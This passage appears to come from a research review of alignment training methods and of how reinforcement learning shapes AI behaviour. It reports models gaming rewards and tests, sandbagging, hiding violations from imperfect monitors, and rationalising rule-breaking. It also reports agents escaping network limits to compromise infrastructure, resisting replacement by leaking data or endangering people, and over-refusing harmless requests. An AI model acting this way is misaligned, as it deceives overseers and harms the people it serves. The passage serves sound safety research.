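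Suppose the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the alignment example uses the first. Mixing trains the model to raise that word's probability. If the probabilities become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss on the example falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but the KL penalty rises from 0 to 0.36 because the model has moved away from its original behavior.

This difference probably explains much of the advantage. Azarbal and colleagues found that mixing made models overfit the alignment examples at the expense of alignment elsewhere, so the examples became a proxy for alignment. Giving them enough weight to prevent misalignment reduced performance on the task. The KL penalty trains the model to keep its existing behavior, including how likely it is to give answers it would rarely choose, so memorizing particular answers has no benefit. It also preserves any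 faults the original model shows on those examples.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. Every proposed answer was correct, so the model always agreed. None of the examples were sycophantic, but the confirmation requests fitted the rule "confirm what the user says" as well as the rule "confirm correct answers".

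The model got better at these problems and at finding remainders, a related operation that was absent from the data. It also began to confirm users' mistakes about arithmetic, capital cities and medicine, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The effect was stronger for mathematics than for the other subjects.

The researchers used examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities as alignment data. Protection depended heavily on the topic of the examples, and only those about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy about greatest common divisors. Results also varied widely between runs, so the ranking of methods is less certain here than in the medical experiment. Safe LoRA did poorly, perhaps because the difference between a base model and its aligned version captures refusals but not resistance to sycophancy. Ordinary post-training may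 even increase sycophancy.

A toy experiment reproduced the pattern. The researchers taught a Gemma model to assign colors to points according to an accompanying word from one of several categories. They then trained it on reversed colors for words about positive emotions, and accuracy in every other category fell from 100 percent to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data restored the right answers for that word but did little for categories left out of the data. Adding five words from one category somewhat improved accuracy in the categories still left out. More varied alignment data can therefore help protect behaviors it doesn't cover, but developers still need examples close to the behavior they want to keep.

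### Learning safety from a cautious copy

Developers could avoid some of this damage by doing safety training last. But that training can then reduce the model's reasoning ability, a cost called the *safety tax*. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that part of the cost comes from making a model imitate complete answers that it would not have written itself. Their method, OPSA, instead corrects the model as it writes:

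1. Make a frozen copy of the model to act as the teacher. Give the teacher an extra instruction, which encourages refusal when the request is harmful and helpfulness when it is harmless.
2. Let the model being trained, the student, answer the request without the instruction.
3. At each token of the student's answer, compare its predictions with the teacher's, and train the student to match them.

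The loss for a request $q$ with teacher instruction $c$ is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid q)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_T(\cdot\mid c,q,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's predictions and $y_{<t}$ is the student's answer so far. Where the two already agree, the student learns almost nothing, so most of the mathematics and other skills in its answers stay as they were. The student never sees the instruction, so its safety does not depend on having that prompt in use.

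This works only if the teacher is safer than the student. Fu and colleagues measured the *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one, and chose the best of 30 instructions. In tests with three instructions on each of three models, a higher flip rate always led to less harmful behavior after training.

They compared OPSA with two methods that fine-tune on fixed answers. SafeChain uses answers from a larger model, and ThinkSafe uses safe answers that the model itself wrote earlier. These are averages over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters:

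| Method | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

OPSA scored 4.00 points higher than ThinkSafe on a combined safety score and 3.04 points higher on reasoning. It nearly eliminated the loss of reasoning ability, but the models refused ten times as many harmless requests as before. Gains were largest for the smaller models.

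Although OPSA's updates concentrate on the first few tokens, it was strongest against attacks that supply a harmful opening. These attacks never succeeded against two of the five models. One likely reason is that the student's own attempts include bad openings, and the teacher then shows it how to recover, as the examples of Qi and colleagues do. OPSA was less reliable against an attacker that kept revising its prompts in response to the model's answers, and it did worse than ThinkSafe against this attacker on three of the five models.

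### Collapse into cautious answers

Self-distillation can also make a model safer by making it less useful. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, to match a copy of itself that had read a set of safety principles. In one comparison with the original model, the trained model's win rate rose from the baseline of 50 percent to 64.5 percent for safety but fell to 25 percent for helpfulness. When a user asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and criticized them as abusive, while the trained model began by declining to help.

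Wen and colleagues first checked whether the student was copying phrases from the principles, but found very little overlap in wording. The problem began with the teacher, whose answers became short, cautious and repetitive when it was given the principles. The training objective then exaggerated this change because it used reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which heavily penalizes answers that are unlikely under the teacher. If the teacher gives a short refusal 99 percent of the time and a full explanation 1 percent of the time, a student that always refuses incurs a penalty of just 0.01. Under forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), the penalty would be infinite.

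Adding some forward KL kept most of the helpfulness, with a win rate of 45.9 percent, but the safety gain almost disappeared. Fu and colleagues mixed forward and reverse KL equally and gave the teacher separate instructions for harmless requests, which may be why their models avoided such a severe collapse. The two studies also used different models and data, so the cause is uncertain.

According to the researchers, a safety principle specifies what a model should avoid but not what it should write instead. If safety and expressiveness conflict inside the model, pressure toward safety also reduces expressiveness. Their remedy, COPSD, fine-tunes the teacher on a mixture of safe answers and full, expressive ones before self-distillation begins. It improved both safety and helpfulness in tests of three models on 12 benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning is an alternative to self-distillation.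 In the first comparison, it reached a safety win rate of 63.8 percent while keeping helpfulness at 50.7 percent, though on another benchmark its score for complying with safe requests fell from 95.0 to 51.8.

### Documents about intended behavior

Developers can also prepare a model before post-training so that it draws the right lesson from later examples. *Alignment midtraining* trains a model on documents that describe how an AI system should behave. *Alignment training via grafting avoids post-training erosion* (StevenWagter and Dumas, 2026) cites a July 2026 paper by Cho and colleagues as part of the evidence that such documents help good behavior generalize when a model is trained on them before post-training.

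Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated the effect with preferences about cheese. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that gave different explanations for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other's to a fondness for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed the preferences without giving a reason.

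The first model later preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats fitted both values equally well, and the documents determined which value each model learned. Training on the documents without the cheese chats had a weaker effect, so the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

Li and colleagues then tested dilemmas like those in *Teaching Claude Why*. The model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. Its training documents explained how to think about being replaced and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The later training examples were ordinary conversations without tools.

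| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misaligned | Qwen3-32B misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to this result. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same misalignment rate. But when Qwen3-32B received many more examples with written reasoning, its misalignment rate came close to zero with or without the documents. The test could no longer separate the two approaches, so Li and colleagues call for harder tests.

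The content of the documents also mattered. After training on a bare list of five rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions 20 percent of the time. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12 percent, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2 percent.

### How post-training erodes the effect

The documents' influence on a model has to last through all later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, about 340 million tokens, describing fictional AI systems that behave well. For comparison, they trained a second copy on stories of AI systems behaving badly and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training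 on mathematics, code and similar tasks.

On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the copies ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good stories and the copy trained on bad ones mostly did about equally well. The good stories helped more in a blackmail test, and the bad stories helped more in a test of concern for human well-being. When the three models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

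This is evidence that the effect faded, but not that reasoning training made the models less aligned, since scores on most of the conversation tests rose during reinforcement learning. The result also does not contradict Li and colleagues' findings, because OpenAI used stories about other AI systems instead of explanations of the model's own principles. OpenAI also deliberately left out the safety examples that would normally follow, which were essential in Li and colleagues' experiments.

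### Training the change separately

StevenWagter and Dumas propose keeping the alignment change out of reach of post-training. One copy of the base model learns from the alignment documents while another goes through post-training. Developers then calculate how the first copy's weights changed and add that change to the second copy. In its simplest form, this *weight grafting* gives

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{post-trained}}+(\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

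Developers use this technique to add a wanted change, whereas GRAFT deletes an unwanted one, so the two are separate despite the technique's name. Post-training cannot erode the added change because the model being trained never contains it.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* is a precedent for the proposal. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show its opposite. The difference between the two copies' weights gives a direction that developers can add to or subtract from a model's weights, and the researchers used it to reduce sycophancy. In an accompanying post of the same name, they acknowledge that their tasks were simple and that they checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

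In a small experiment, StevenWagter and Dumas applied a graft to a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Cheating attempts fell from 58 out of 60 (97 percent) to 7 out of 60 (12 percent). If the attempts were independent, sampling error alone would put the second rate between about 6 and 22 percent. The researchers adapted an existing setup and present the result only as a sign that an independently trained graft can change a post-trained model's behavior. The experiment cannot establish how well grafting works on larger models or other kinds of misbehavior.

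Grafting also assumes that a change learned in the base model has a similar effect after post-training has moved the other weights. That assumption becomes less safe the further the weights move. Training in parallel also prevents the documents from influencing what the model learns from post-training examples. In the cheese experiment, that influence determined which value the model learned. Developers who want to keep that influence would have to include the relevant examples when they train the graft.

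## What survives reinforcement learning in large language models

Good behavior that a model learns from examples or documents has to survive reinforcement learning on coding, research and other practical tasks. OpenAI's midtraining study found that little of the documents' effect remained after such training. Training on these tasks can also teach the model to break safety rules if doing so helps it earn reward.

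In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that such behavior results from training for reward, even in a model that appears to understand its safety instructions.

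### When breaking a rule pays

Baum considers an agent that earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Let $g$ be the extra reward from breaking a rule, $p$ the chance of detection and $L$ the penalty. Breaking the rule pays on average when

$$g>pL$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 5, breaking the rule has a positive expected return only if the monitor detects less than 20 percent of violations. The expected penalty is 0.5 at 10 percent detection and 1.5 at 30 percent.

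The detection rate can change during training. If it starts at 30 percent but the model finds a form of the violation that the monitor catches only 15 percent of the time, that form increases expected reward, and reinforcement learning makes it more common. More training can therefore make a model less safe, as Baum points out. An average detection rate can also mislead. A monitor that catches 55 percent of one kind of violation and 5 percent of another, equally common kind catches 30 percent overall, but the second kind still increases expected reward. GRAFT avoids this incentive by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward.

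Raising the penalty to 50 would lower the break-even point to 2 percent. Economists have long argued that severe penalties can make up for rare inspections, and AI developers can set penalties as high as they like. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. The evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not be able to learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no penalty is high enough to deter every type.

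The third condition failed in the Hugging Face incident. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and stopping earned nothing. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would take away only credit they could not earn honestly, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse than giving up.

One remedy is to give some credit for stopping or for reporting that a task cannot be done. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows that this is not enough by itself. Unpunished cheating is still the better strategy on solvable tasks whenever it takes less effort than honest work. A penalty for detected cheating can correct that, but on unsolvable tasks it favors concealed cheating over open cheating if concealment reduces the net reward by less than the penalty would. Removing the reward for cheating works better in Hochberg's model, because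 cheating then earns less than honest work on solvable tasks and less than giving up on unsolvable ones. In practice, developers would have to build tasks in which even undetected cheating earns no reward.

Baum is more broadly concerned with how a model learns to interpret rules. A model can treat a rule as evidence of what the designers want, which helps it behave well in cases the rule does not mention. But if breaking the rule earns reward, training favors treating it as an obstacle to get around. Baum accepts that better monitors help, but expects developers and models to keep outdoing each other in a contest where even one loss for the developers might be unacceptable.

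### Rules that hold only in alignment training

Developers also train models directly on safe behavior, but a model may learn to follow the rules only during that training. Suppose a fifth of training episodes are alignment training, where breaking a rule loses the model 5 points. The rest are practical tasks, where breaking one gains it 0.5 points on average after penalties.

| Policy | Average gain from breaking rules |
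|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 0 |
| Always break it | −0.6 |
| Follow it only in alignment training | +0.4 |

A model does best to follow the rule everywhere unless it can tell the two settings apart. In that case the third policy does better, and more alignment training of the same kind would not change that. According to Baum, this is how a model could explain a safety rule well when asked and still ignore it during a cyberattack. Anthropic's November 2025 production study found a similar split between chats and agentic tests.

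The calculation shows which policy earns the most reward, but training may not find that policy. The online post *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that the result depends on how easily a model can distinguish its training environments and on how strongly training pushes it to reuse internal circuits. Strong pressure to reuse circuits could favor one rule for both alignment episodes and ordinary work. Developers can also make the two harder to tell apart, for example by giving alignment episodes the tools and long tasks of ordinary work.

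### Reasoning that justifies a violation

Reinforcement learning can change a model's reasoning even when the reward depends only on the result. When an attempt scores well, training makes the whole attempt more likely, including any argument that a rule did not apply. Attempts in which the model took the rule seriously and gave up the gain from breaking it score lower. Baum concludes that training can favor *motivated reasoning*, in which a model looks for reasons to support a conclusion it already prefers.

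*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) tested for motivated reasoning by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score models' reasoning during training, from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Gemini also saw each user's request and the written principles the models were supposed to follow. Motivated reasoning increased during training on every task, and the models used it to justify behavior that contradicted those principles. According to the paper, such justifications can also mislead monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning.

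Motivated reasoning can also spread to models that never went through the reinforcement learning. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) started with a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to prefer gambles and sometimes rationalized its choices. Student models fine-tuned on its answers also became motivated reasoners, and the effect appeared in three model families. It could occur even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice. No answer to these dilemmas broke a rule, so a filter that removes rule violations from training data would not catch them.

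### Do models learn to seek reward?

A model that pursues whatever its grader rewards is called a *reward-seeker*. If the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that pursues the intended objective. Researchers therefore need distinguishing cases, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, had three main steps:

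1. Take a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through reinforcement learning.
2. Fine-tune it on synthetic documents stating that the grader rewards one behavior, while users or developers want another. Fine-tune another copy on documents that state the opposite preference for the grader.
3. Give both copies the same choices and measure how often each sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

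| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test that only rewards honesty would have shown an improvement, even though the model had become much more willing to break a promise for reward. It often stated this choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Across coding and alignment tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training.

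The method also detected reward hacking that researchers had trained into gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The average shift toward the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 percent in the original model to 86 percent in the trained one. This supports the method as a measure of reward-seeking, though the choices were artificial and the o3 run lacked the safety training a released model would receive.

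The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the cause of the different results is unknown.

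The variety of training tasks may affect which behaviors survive reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about reward, with behavior that earns reward without such reasoning. In this model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out. Intuitively, a habit such as checking array sizes helps only on some tasks, while working out what the grader wants can help on all of them. Even if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, increasing the diversity of training by some fixed factor can still make it dominate. Diverse training helped agents learn the intended goal in the cheese mazes, where the reward was correct. Here, it could also strengthen the pursuit of reward itself, a proxy that works across all tasks.

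### Measuring which traits training selects

Arguments about which traits training favors are usually qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), from Apollo Research with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause instead of only suppressing the traits.

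A simple selection model from evolutionary biology illustrates why the distinction matters. If training reproduced attempts in proportion to their reward, the share $q$ of attempts with some trait would change in one round by

$$\Delta q=q\,\frac{r_{\text{trait}}-\bar r}{\bar r}$$

where $r_{\text{trait}}$ is the average reward of attempts with the trait and $\bar r$ is the average of all attempts. Suppose a tenth of attempts mention the grader and earn 0.9 on average, while the rest earn 0.6. The overall average is 0.63, so the share rises from 10 to about 14 percent.

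The trait need not cause the higher reward. For example, longer reasoning might help the model solve problems and also happen to mention the grader more often. A penalty on mentioning the grader would then leave the original pressure in place and might only change what the model writes. If the model instead mentions the grader because it is working out how to exploit it, developers need to fix the grader. This formula simplifies real reinforcement learning, in which an update for one attempt also changes the probabilities of others.

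Anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from covertly pursuing misaligned goals, shows why developers need to know what they are reinforcing. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that such training could greatly reduce covert behavior but not eliminate it, and the models' growing ability to recognize tests complicated the results. Apollo Research warns that if a model only pretends to be aligned during training, rewards meant for honesty instead reinforce reasoning about how to satisfy the overseers, which would strengthen the scheming that the training was supposed to remove.

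In an online comment, Højmark described a model that had gone through anti-scheming training and then capability training. It often tried to work out an evaluation's purpose and grading criteria instead of addressing the task directly. In tests for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly, it often seemed to conclude that it was supposed to do badly, and then did. The comment draws on an analysis in an earlier draft of the anti-scheming study, so this evidence is preliminary. But it suggests that a model can keep trying to pass alignment tests without keeping the intended objective.

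### Fewer visible violations

The newest models misbehave less in many tests. In December 2026, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covered a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. The pre-release tests summarized in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* include an especially large improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

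However, in 41 to 51 percent of samples, Astra stated that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo Research had only three days for testing, two of them with access to the model's written reasoning. It concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

The model's statements that it was being tested probably do not fully explain the drop. If the same range applied to the labeling test, at least 49 percent of its runs contained no such statement. Even if all the falsification had occurred in those runs, the rate among them would have been about 0.35 percent, about a hundredth of the earlier model's. But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, so calculations based on its written reasoning cannot rule out unstated awareness.

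Google's Gemini 4 Argon presents the same difficulty. It misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but it also stated more often that it was being tested, which made Apollo Research less confident in that finding. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, Argon greeted the evaluators in its written reasoning and considered how to be honest in both that reasoning and its answer. Reasoning addressed to evaluators is less useful for learning how a model would behave without them.

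A model that recognizes a test can score higher or lower as a result, depending on what it guesses the grader rewards. OpenAI reports that a model may correctly recognize an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, some of the reasoning was so elaborate that the researchers had trouble telling whether the model thought it was in training.

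Reinforcement learning can also improve alignment when developers reward it directly. OpenAI trained models on a set of beneficial traits and found that the models also improved on other alignment tests. Its models' scores on those traits also rose substantially from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026). These results suggest that reinforcement learning does not always erode good behavior, although the graders still determine what counts as good.

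### Automated alignment researchers

When training fixes fail on new cases, AI systems can search for better ones much faster than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the results.

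Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gaps on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent.

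The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The chosen methods also reduced bad behavior in nearly all comparisons using Petri, which generates new scenarios and tests a model over several turns. Searching on only one benchmark did not produce a fix that generalized. Anthropic had the same problem when it trained a model on dilemmas resembling its own test.

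Almost all the methods built their training targets from the small model's own answers and rule-based labels, partly because the rules forbade copying a stronger model. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The best automated methods outperformed experienced human researchers' ideas on all seven problems for which the researchers submitted one. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150.

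The fixes for all ten problems lowered scores for following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the fix for reward hacking lowered a mathematics score by 10 points. These methods passed the capability check because it was designed to catch a collapse in ability and could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The search used Petri scores to select the best dataset, so this result is weaker evidence of generalization than the results on unseen benchmarks.

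A monitor and a second review found that the automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and most of the others involved imitating a benchmark's format or disguising a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The study also did not test whether the fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so they may turn out to be as fragile as the effects of midtraining.

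### What a cheating test measures

Some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt described an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and gave credit only for a win. Astra used Stockfish, a chess engine, in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final answers. But the prompt did not forbid engines, and a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability.

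Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a definition of it as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the definition, played five games without the engine, and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, since a model that used the engine in 30 percent of games would avoid it in all five about one time in six. Still, the contrast with 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance. Astra also gave up the only stated way to score, which is hard to explain if it was only maximizing the stated reward, though it could have inferred that the evaluator cared about something else.

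Hoang also looked for shorter wordings, trying 41 prompts three times each and then testing the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Defining the phrase as "Your own knowledge" still left engine use in three games in ten. Hoang argues that tests should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking a clear one.

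*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found a similar effect in coding tasks where a test contradicted the written specification. Five of seven models cheated to pass the test, in 88 percent of the matching episodes overall. After the researchers added one sentence stating whether the test or the specification should take priority, no model cheated in any of 280 episodes. In 279 of them, the model left the test failing and reported the conflict.

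The models could evidently follow the intended rule, so their behavior under the original instructions shows how they resolve a conflict when the instructions don't. Without the extra sentence, the two Claude models followed the specification, while the other five chose the measured goal. Those five sometimes called the tests "the source of truth" or treated the prohibition as applying only in normal cases. Their reasoning resembles the motivated reasoning that reinforcement learning can strengthen, although the study did not trace its cause.

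In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that clearer wording does not solve the practical problem. Hoang could try dozens of prompts and see which one worked, but someone who gives an AI system an important task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. A test with every ambiguity removed measures whether a model obeys an explicit rule, so testing whether it has learned the intended objective also requires instructions that leave something out.
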